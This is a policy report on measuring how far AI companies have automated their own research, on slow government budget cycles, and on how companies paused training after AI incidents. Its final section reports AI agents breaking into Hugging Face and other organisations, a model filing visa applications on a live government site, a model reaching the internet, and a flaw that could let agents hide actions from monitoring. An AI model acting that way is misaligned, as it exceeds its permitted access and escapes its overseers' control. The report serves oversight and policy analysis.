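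To measure researchers' time, a company would install software that sorts what is on their screens into activities such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI's output. A large shift from doing the work to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation, though a change in the company's priorities may also alter how researchers spend their time. The software can't record the time someone spends thinking about a problem on the way home, or that an hour of checking code is more tiring than an hour of writing it. Chan and colleagues want both the mean and the median across researchers, which could differ a lot. If a tenth of the researchers handed over nearly all their coding to AI, the mean would change while the median might not.

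The figures on computing power would show how much goes to training, experiments, serving customers and internal inference, which means running finished models for the company's own staff. If internal use grows faster than customers' use, AI is probably doing more of the research. Comparing the two helps to separate automation from the company's growth. But the share of computing power that goes to internal use can fall even when automation doesn't. If AI agents use 5% of a company's computing power and a new version does the same work with a fifth as much, their share drops to about 1%.

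OpenAI has published one such figure. In July it reported that internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months as a share of its research computing. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. But it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would mean very different things. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any company spends on running AI for research.

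Computing's share of research spending is easier to calculate, since companies already keep the accounts. It should rise as AI replaces human work. If a company spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else, mainly staff, the share is 75%. But a 50% rise in the price of computing would raise it to 82% without any automation, and one very large training run could do the same. The share could also fall as automation advances. AI may make good researchers more valuable until the last human tasks are automated, and if the company had to double their pay, the share would fall to about 60%. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the share alongside how the company divides its computing power, to separate spending on AI workers from spending on training.

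Comparison trials give the same research tasks to people working alone, AI working alone and people working with AI. They can correct mistaken impressions that surveys miss. In 2025, for example, a METR trial found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, who thought the tools had sped them up. If AI alone does best, companies could probably automate more. If mixed teams do best, people are still adding something, but the reason depends on how the teams work. The trial can show whether human review helps if a person reviews everything, but not if the team just divides up the tasks.

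The choice of tasks can decide the result of a trial. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies' recent tests generally show models beating people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often failing at complex debugging. A trial made up of optimisation problems would therefore suggest that automation was much closer than a trial made up of debugging would. Trials from different years are also hard to compare because their human participants have different skills.

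### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

In June, Anthropic released internal data on how much Claude contributes to its own development. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's put the share at over 90%. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though The Decoder noted that the real productivity gain was unclear.

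Anthropic has found that reviewing code now holds its engineers back more than writing it. As The Next Web reports, the company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes up a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose writing code took half of all research time and became eight times faster. Research as a whole would be 1.8 times as fast, and even if writing code took no time at all, research would only be twice as fast.

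That may explain why Anthropic's estimate of the overall effect is modest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up doesn't contradict this, because it covers faster progress from any cause, not only from the use of AI.

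In September, Anthropic published an index of AI's role in its research. Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, in both cases under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so more lenient ratings could raise the index without any change in the work. The index also has a cut-off, so if a lot of work fell just short of the standard for "leading" in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have caused a large rise by August.

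OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people directing the work. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's definition, but it means the system often can't be left alone for a working day.

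In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam drew a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data. He read the results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with research that is rapidly automating itself. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, but such a gain may barely move the 80% measure in Naam's later analysis. Measures set at lower success rates are also useful for detecting an acceleration, because they change earlier.

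The table shows who produced each of the main figures.

| Figure | Who rated or measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes at least 80% of Anthropic's code | Anthropic | More code isn't the same as more progress |
| Anthropic's staff are four times as productive | The staff themselves | People may misjudge their own productivity |
| Technical workers are 1.4 to 2 times as productive | The workers, in a METR survey | The same |
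| Claude beat people at research decisions 64% of the time in April | Anthropic | Covers one part of research |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research | Anthropic's models | The judge comes from the company that it rates |
| Anthropic's research is less than twice as fast because of AI | Anthropic | Nobody can observe the same research without AI |
| OpenAI has an automated research intern | OpenAI | People often have to step in |
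| Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast | METR, with Anthropic's data | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

Only METR's two figures come from outside the companies, and one of those is from a survey of self-assessments. Anthropic could have used the fourfold figure to claim that its research was already moving much faster, but it gave a much more cautious estimate in its risk report. That makes the cautious estimate somewhat more credible, though a company worried about regulation might also prefer a low number.

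### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Even with better figures, experts might still disagree as much as they did at a workshop in July 2025. Toner and colleagues organised it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and wrote it up in January 2026. The table sets out four pictures of how research works that lay behind the disagreement. Its last column applies them to Anthropic's index, which didn't exist at the time.

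| Picture | What happens as AI does more research | A likely reading of the rise to 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each gain speeds up the next one, and AI soon overcomes any bottleneck | The remaining 74% will follow quickly |
| Fizzle | Automation continues, but each further gain takes more research than the last one made possible | The share may keep rising while capabilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and limit the overall pace | Claude has taken the easy tasks |
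| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI can't yet do | Human work has changed and remains central |

When a model struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a limit on its general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the model to the computer and thought better tools would soon fix the problem. Similarly, the delays in code review at Anthropic could be a lasting limit, or code review could be the next job AI takes over.

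New data could still favour one picture over another. If time records showed researchers repeatedly moving into kinds of work that hadn't existed a year earlier, that would support the expanding pie. If each added point of capability raised research productivity by more than the last, over several generations of models, the fizzle would become harder to defend. Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas and finally to setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and warn that evidence about them may appear only shortly before AI automates the whole process.

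The participants also disagreed about how automated research would affect the rest of the world. Some thought that AI able to do its own research would be good at almost everything else. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, in each field it entered. If the second view is right, there could be a useful delay between automated research inside a company and large effects outside it. The participants still broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and that governments should start preparing for one.

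### How outsiders could learn more

Public disclosure lets anyone check a company's figures against what else they know. Cunningham and colleagues most want to see how quickly each company's algorithms are improving, how it divides research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of its technical advances AI produced. They also propose an easy way to find out whether a shortage of staff or computing power is slowing research. A company could ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. When disclosure is voluntary, however, companies may choose figures that attract investors or avoid revealing their methods.

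Confidential reports could include more sensitive details. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up systems to receive them and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. They suggest that the reports start with AI's role in major decisions, AI's attempts to subvert research, how companies divide their computing power, and computing's share of spending. In the United States, companies could send the reports to CAISI, the federal testing centre, under voluntary partnerships. Toner and colleagues note that the government could also compel disclosure under existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act.

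Compulsory reporting has drawbacks. Some workshop participants who had worked in government said that companies were already willing to share information informally. Once the law required it, company lawyers might control what officials heard, and a fixed list of questions could soon go out of date. Companies might also understate automation if they feared that a high figure would bring restrictions, and officials who received only the final numbers would be unlikely to notice.

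Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access to its data, could check the numbers and ask new questions as the research changes. METR's November assessment shows how much such access can reveal, but METR could examine the data only because Anthropic invited it. In September, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. For early warning, the most important condition would be that evaluators can alert a government without first asking the company.

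Whistleblowers can't provide regular figures, but they can reveal that the official ones are wrong or that a company is hiding a dangerous development. Most existing protections apply to people who report illegal conduct. They may not help an employee who reports that a company has handed most of its research to AI with little supervision, because that may be legal. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, includes protections designed for employees of these companies.

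The risk framework that SB 53 requires from large developers must also cover internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But Toner and colleagues judged in January that neither this law nor the European Union's code of practice did much to reveal how far companies had automated their research. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used for training, but it may not apply to models used only internally and outside Europe. New York's RAISE Act, another state law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

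## How budget cycles compare with the pace of AI

Confidential reports and embedded evaluators help a government only if it employs people who can interpret the findings, and it usually has to budget for those people long before they start work. In the United States, planning for a federal budget begins about 18 months before the financial year it covers, and Congress often approves the money late. If AI models' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows more than 20-fold in 18 months.

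### One American budget request, step by step

CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is waiting for a larger budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The dates for the early steps below come from the government's standard calendar, and those for the later steps are actual dates.

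- **Spring 2025.** Agencies and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) start planning for 2027, about 18 months ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025).
- **September 2025.** Agencies send their requests to OMB. The White House issued its research priorities for 2027 on 23 September, when agencies should have been finishing those requests. Earlier administrations usually did this in August, as FABBS's *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (2025) notes.
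- **Late November 2025.** OMB tells each agency how much of its request it has approved, a step called passback. OMB (2025) gives the end of November as the usual time.
- **April 2026.** The President sends his budget to Congress. The legal deadline was 2 February, but the White House planned to send it on 3 April, according to Scholtes (2026), in *Trump to send Congress his budget request April 3*.
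- **By mid-June 2026.** House appropriators have drafted their own figures for NIST. Like the President, they would cut its laboratory budget by about 14%, so CAISI's increase would have to come out of a shrinking total.
- **2 September 2026.** The President signs a stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December.
- **12 November 2026.** Senate appropriators release their version of the bill that covers NIST.
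- **30 November 2026.** None of the twelve annual spending bills is law. The House has passed three and the Senate none, as IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports.

The stopgap law, called a continuing resolution, mostly keeps programmes at the previous year's funding. Such laws normally also bar agencies from starting new activities. Congress passed this one unusually early. The final vote came on 1 September, a month before the fiscal year began (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). That removed both the risk of a shutdown in October and the pressure to finish the full-year budget by then.

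OMB can ask for exceptions, known as anomalies, to a continuing resolution. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that OMB's latest list assumes another continuing resolution until 31 March 2027. The exceptions it describes include $2 billion for NASA's Artemis moon programme, $5 billion for missile defence and more than $20 billion for submarines, but none is for AI testing. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains that a delay would give them more influence over the final bills. CAISI's $17 million increase therefore depends on a dispute that has almost nothing to do with it. The Senate bill that would fund NIST would provide $81 billion in total, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and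 Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

At last year's level, CAISI has about $0.9 million a month to spend, compared with $2.3 million under the request. Suppose the stopgap funding lasts until the end of March and Congress then grants the full $28 million. CAISI would have spent $5.5 million in the first half of the year and would have $22.5 million left for the second. To use it all by the end of September, it would have to quadruple its monthly spending at once, to a rate of $45 million a year, with no assurance that the next budget would pay for the people it had hired.

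After Congress passes the law, OMB has to release the money to the agency in portions, and the agency then commits it by hiring people or signing contracts. The actual payments come later still. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that NIST's 2026 spending plan is also subject to an executive branch review, and that Congress finished its work for that year only at the end of January, four months into the fiscal year. Such delays are normal. Congress has passed all its regular spending bills on time in only four years since the 1970s, most recently for fiscal 1997.

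With a stopgap until the end of March, CAISI's new money would arrive about two years after planning for it began.

Congress is also considering a bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise funding for it. A House committee approved the bill on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Authorisation permits funding but doesn't provide it, so CAISI would still depend on the annual spending bills. For 2026, the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ allowed "up to" $10 million, so CAISI could receive less.

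### Longer cycles in Britain, the EU and China

The British government plans further ahead but can change course more easily. Its Spending Review of June 2025 set departments' day-to-day budgets until March 2029 and their capital budgets until March 2030. The Treasury started the main phase of the review in December 2024, about 16 months before the new budgets took effect in April 2026. It plans to hold a review every two years, so the 2027 review should replace the budgets for the last years of the current plan before those years begin. Parliament votes on the money annually, and ministers can usually start something new within a department's total without waiting for the next review.

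The European Union's budget framework lasts seven years. The European Commission proposed the current one, for 2021–2027, in May 2018, and member states adopted it in December 2020, two weeks before it took effect. The Commission proposed the next one, for 2028–2034, in July 2025, so an assumption about AI in that proposal could affect spending more than nine years later. The totals are hard to change because member states have to agree on the framework unanimously and the European Parliament has to consent. Member states did revise the current framework in February 2024, largely to pay for aid to Ukraine, and the EU also passes an annual budget within the seven-year limits.

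China's fifteenth five-year plan covers 2026 to 2030. The Communist Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for it in October 2025, and the National People's Congress approved the full plan in March 2026. The plan sets priorities and targets, while annual budgets provide the money. Chinese leaders can also act without waiting for a new plan. The State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI through the economy, in August 2025, seven months before the new plan was approved.

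### How quickly a budget's assumptions age

The table shows how many times the time horizon would double during each planning period, using a recent estimate of the doubling time and METR's longer-run one.

| Planning period | Example | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | US annual spending bills | 3 | 1.7 |
| 2 years | CAISI's increase, from planning to first money | 6 | 3.4 |
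| 3 years | UK day-to-day budgets | 9 | 5.1 |
| 5 years | China's five-year plan | 15 | 8.6 |
| 7 years | EU budget framework | 21 | 12 |

Twenty-one doublings would make the time horizon about two million times longer, but nobody has good evidence that the trend will last seven years. The rows for longer periods are better read as a warning that officials can't know what AI will be able to do by the end of those periods.

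Estimates of AI progress can change even within the shorter periods in the table. When American agencies were writing their 2027 budget requests in autumn 2025, the UK AI Security Institute still estimated a doubling time of eight months for hacking tasks. It later cut that estimate to less than five months, so a request based on the older figure would have been out of date before the President sent it to Congress.

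The table measures how out of date a plan becomes, not how much a government should spend. If the time horizon grows eightfold in a year, a testing centre with 50 staff will need harder tests and probably more computing power, but may still need about 50 people.

A testing centre's salaries and rent are fairly predictable over three years, but its list of planned tests may be obsolete after one. A finance ministry could therefore fix the centre's total budget for three years and let the centre's director decide every few months how to spend it. The centre would have the stability it needs to hire people without having to follow a plan written for older models.

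### Company money and public money

Large technology companies can revise their spending plans every quarter. Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, puts private capital spending on AI infrastructure at more than $400 billion in 2025 (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending between them for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026).

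Two of the four had raised their plans again by the end of July. Alphabet, Google's parent company, began the year planning to spend $175–185 billion. By July it planned to spend $195–205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). Amazon raised its plan from about $200 billion in February to the roughly $220 billion reported in Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). Over the same months, CAISI's request for an extra $17 million got as far as draft bills.

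CAISI's current budget is about $10 million. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that this is about an eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Alphabet's increase alone, about $20 billion at the midpoint, is about 2,000 times CAISI's current budget.

That comparison shows the difference in scale, but not how large a testing centre should be, because Alphabet is buying chips and buildings while CAISI mostly needs skilled people. Company plans are also forecasts, so a firm can announce an increase in July and still wait a long time for power and equipment. It is more useful to compare who has to agree to the spending. A company needs its board's approval and has to keep its investors content, while a federal agency needs the agreement of its department,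 OMB, both chambers of Congress and the President.

The cost of CAISI's work is a better benchmark for its budget. Fist and colleagues wanted CAISI to receive at least $84 million a year, three times what the White House requested. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for full funding of NIST's AI work, and the Associated Press reports that OpenAI has also called for more money and support for CAISI.

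CAISI has other problems besides money. In April it had a director for only a few days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now acting director. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and the government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Even if Congress quickly approved a larger budget, it would be hard to spend the money well without a permanent director.

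### When governments have moved faster

Governments sometimes start spending within weeks. The table compares three such cases with CAISI's increase.

| Programme | Decision | First visible result | Time taken | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce | 24 April 2023 | Outside testers at work by 7 September 2023 | Under 20 weeks | An existing department and no need for a new law |
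| Operation Warp Speed | 15 May 2020 | AstraZeneca agreement on 21 May 2020 | 6 days | Money already voted, and an agency with experience of vaccine contracts |
| US Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund | 25 January 2020 | Money available for the Covid response | Days | Unexpired money and a condition set in advance |
| CAISI's increase | Spring 2025 | None by early December 2026 | Over 18 months | Not applicable |

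The British government announced its taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. It appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as chair in June 2023, and he reported to the prime minister. By early September the taskforce had recruited researchers and was working with outside groups, including ARC Evals (now METR). In November the government turned it into what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Ministers could move quickly because they put the taskforce inside an existing department. They also relied on outside organisations that already knew how to test models while the taskforce hired its own staff.

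Operation Warp Speed was the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. Its six days are impressive but slightly misleading, because much of the work was done earlier. Congress provided emergency money in March 2020, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, a federal agency that had funded vaccines since 2006, signed agreements with Johnson & Johnson and Moderna before the programme was named. For the Pfizer vaccine, officials used a contracting consortium that the military had already set up. Under the $1.95 billion agreement, Pfizer would be paid only after regulators had authorised the vaccine and it had delivered doses, so the government could commit early without paying for a vaccine that failed.

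In February 2016 the White House asked Congress for $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus, but Congress approved a smaller sum only at the end of September. In the meantime, officials diverted more than $500 million, most of it left over from the response to Ebola. That delay led Congress to create the reserve fund in 2018 with $50 million that doesn't expire. The health secretary can use the money after declaring a public health emergency, or when one seems likely to begin soon.

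The second condition mattered in 2020, when the secretary drew on the fund six days before declaring an emergency over Covid. About $105 million was available for the early response. Congress's first emergency spending law followed on 6 March, which was quick by normal standards because the White House had requested the money only on 24 February. Even so, the reserve fund gave officials money almost six weeks earlier.

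All three cases relied on preparation. In the two American ones, a pandemic had either begun or seemed likely, which made agreement much easier. The British taskforce is the most encouraging precedent for AI because the government funded it before any AI disaster. But it was a small programme that took no power away from anyone, so its speed is weak evidence that a government could impose burdensome restrictions as quickly.

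### Building speed into an ordinary budget

A legislature can let agencies carry unspent funds into later years, which makes a late budget less disruptive and gives managers less reason to rush their spending each September. The drawback is that legislators may take unspent money back. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* describes the history of the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help federal agencies replace old computer systems. Congress has since given the fund anything from $5 million to $1 billion in a year, and in 2024 it took back $100 million. A reserve for an AI emergency would face the same risk in every year without an emergency, because it would seem unnecessary.

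Transfer authority lets officials move money from one account to another. For 2027, the White House proposed letting agencies transfer up to $100 million a year of uncommitted money into the Technology Modernization Fund, with OMB approval. Both chambers' draft bills instead provide $5 million of new money. Moving money between programmes within the same account, known as reprogramming, is usually easier, though agencies often have to notify congressional committees first. Even a small amount of flexibility would be enough to fund CAISI's requested increase, which is about 2% of NIST's laboratory budget.

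A contingency reserve sets money aside for needs that nobody can specify yet. Britain's general reserve, the Contingencies Fund, lends departments cash for urgent spending before Parliament has voted for it. The fund is normally limited to 2% of the previous year's authorised spending, but Parliament raised the limit to 50% in March 2020. An AI reserve could follow the American disease fund and release money when a set condition is met, such as a finding by the national testing institute that a new model can run cyberattacks unaided.

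Agencies also need to put their money to use. Stanley says that since July 2025 his office has cut the time for awarding some contracts from years to as little as 45 days. It did so with "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. The 45 days is a best case, and he was defending his office's record before Congress. He also describes renting existing computing power while the Pentagon builds its own data centres, which avoids a three-to-five-year wait. A testing institute could do the same, and rented capacity is much easier to give up later.

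Hiring is often slower. American federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a job in 2023, and security clearances can add months. In December 2023 the government gave agencies "direct-hire" authority for several kinds of AI job, which lets them skip some of the usual steps for ranking candidates. Secondments from universities can also help. Neither changes the fact that AI companies can offer experienced researchers several times a government salary.

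These tools work best together. A reserve fund is of little use if every contract takes a year, and officials can do little with direct-hire authority if they have no money for salaries. If the tools together cut the time it takes to expand a testing centre from 24 months to six, officials could wait longer before starting. With a four-month doubling time, the trigger formula would put the start at a time horizon about 23 times as long as the one for a 24-month expansion.

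### What slow budgets protect

Legislators have good reasons to keep most spending slow. Controlling public money is one of their main checks on a government, and flexible funds weaken that check. In 2019, after Congress refused to pay for most of President Trump's border wall, his administration used transfer authority to move $2.5 billion to it from elsewhere in the defence budget. A president might similarly use an AI fund with a vague purpose to pay for data centres for favoured companies, or to monitor critics. Akin reports that Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House Appropriations Committee, wants the final 2027 bills to block a proposed rule that she says would give political appointees much more control over federal spending.

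Speed also makes it harder to check what the government is buying. In 2020, American officials used an existing contract with Emergent BioSolutions to reserve vaccine-making capacity for about $628 million. In early 2021 the company's Baltimore plant contaminated enough Johnson & Johnson vaccine for up to 15 million doses, and the government ended the contract later that year. The British government bought protective equipment quickly in the same period and wrote down its value by £8.7 billion in the first year, partly because prices fell and partly because much of it was unsuitable. Buying nothing would probably have been worse in both cases. Still, a standing contract is useful only if someone has checked that the supplier can do the work.

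AI testing may be especially prone to this kind of mistake. Few officials can judge the quality of an evaluation, and few suppliers are qualified to run one. Some of those suppliers also work for the companies they would test. An ordinary budget process gives auditors and committees time to ask about such conflicts.

The length of the American budget process is a problem well beyond AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* suggests that Congress might examine how it affects investment in information technology. A reasonable compromise is for legislators to set the purpose, maximum sum and conditions in advance, and for officials to decide only when to spend the money. Officials could report each use within days, and auditors could check it afterwards. Legislators would give up some control over timing but keep control over the things that matter most. This arrangement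 suits testing, computing power and emergency staff much better than permanent programmes, which the legislature can debate at its usual pace.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has also told the Pentagon to plan for very advanced AI. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the department's chief financial officer. The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

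The committee has an unusually direct instruction to plan for transformative AI. It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that approach artificial general intelligence. It must also forecast how AI will develop over several time horizons and assess what America's adversaries might do with it. Its strategy must cover the money, people and infrastructure the Pentagon will need, and set measurable goals to guide budget decisions.

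Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months, so it might hold just three or four meetings before its report is due. They worry that its senior members will delegate the work to people with less power to settle disagreements. But they note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to force progress on software and autonomous systems.

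The Pentagon had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the plans within 60 days. As of 30 June, according to Basumallik and colleagues, no public document showed whether the committee existed or had met. Stanley, whose post makes him a member, didn't mention it in his written testimony to Congress in May. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee's creation, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that it missed the deadline.

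The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. The President's budget for fiscal 2028 is due the next day, so the first budget the report could shape from the beginning is the one for fiscal 2029. That fiscal year starts in October 2028, nine months after the committee has to close. The Pentagon could move existing money sooner, or Congress could add money to the 2028 bills. If both wait for the normal cycle, almost three years will pass between the law and the first spending based on the committee's advice, enough time for eight doublings at four months each.

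The same act gives another Pentagon team until June 2027 to design a standard assessment for AI models and until January 2028 to apply it to the department's major systems. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to update their procurement processes so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Under these deadlines, the Pentagon was due to speed up its purchases of new models about eight months before it had a standard way to assess them.

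## What institutions did when warnings came

A government can have money, staff and legal powers ready and still fail to use them when a warning comes. Until July 2026 there was little evidence of how institutions would react to alarming behaviour by AI, because there had been so little such behaviour. Each response since then can be judged by whether the warning led to action in time and whether the institution later reversed that action.

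### Warnings that surfaced months late

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day.

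Other companies soon reported incidents, several of them older. Most of the dates below come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned the cause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8–10 days |
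| Claude breaches three organisations | From April | 30 July | Up to four months |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | 18 September | About four months |
| Claude files 20 visa applications on a live government website | May and August | October | Up to five months |
| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | 20 September | By 25 September | About five days |

Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and Google disclosed Gemini's only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Evidence of a problem can therefore remain in a company's records for months before anyone treats it as a warning. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubled between the Gemini breaches and their disclosure. A government that relied on public announcements could not have started deciding what to do until that disclosure.

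The visa applications did little damage. As Hoefer explains, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a form, and when the copy failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted it. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. Still, a model under test had been using a live government website since May, and the public didn't hear about it until October.

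### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after these incidents. The table gives the intervals.

| Company | Warning | Action | Time to act | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 July: traces the Hugging Face attack to its agents | 18 August: announces a pause in some training | Up to 29 days | Restarts its largest planned run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement |
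| Anthropic | 30 July: discloses Claude's three breaches | By 31 August: has halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training | Up to 32 days after disclosure | The training pause lasts several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September: a research model reaches the internet | Pauses training of its most capable models | About a day | Resumes on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic | No particular incident | Postpones the first training stage of its next model from November | Not applicable | Due to start in January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks |

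OpenAI's August pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety, while ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that only some training had stopped. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

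Twenty-nine days is quick by the standards of public institutions. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by only about 18% in that period. But 23 days after the restart, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error and got onto the internet. Serious weaknesses therefore remained when training resumed, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon, because the August pause may have fixed the weaknesses behind the July attack.

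OpenAI reacted much faster the second time. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company spent the pause having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and that the agents found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

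The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, through an announcement covered in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The delay was twice as long as the pause. Training had already resumed by the time anyone cited the pause in mid-October as evidence of caution.

Outsiders didn't confirm that the repairs were good enough either. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

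The pause was easy to reverse, and some of its benefits lasted after it ended. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it found, and its most advanced models now trained without internet access. The company also shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. That doesn't seem to have slowed the company for long, since Hong's tests at Epoch AI already included GPT-6.2 Astra.

In February, Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause, so its August pause was voluntary. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, recall that the company had said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails held. Despite the pause, Anthropic continued to launch new products, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

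### Anthropic's delay and its critics

Anthropic's next delay, unusually, didn't follow an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the delay freed staff to work on security, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in Anthropic's internal systems. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, which Amodei counted among the company's "costly delays" (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

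Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. But the post also notes that the share prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the delay is probably real, although outsiders have only Anthropic's word for its exact length.

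Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own over time.

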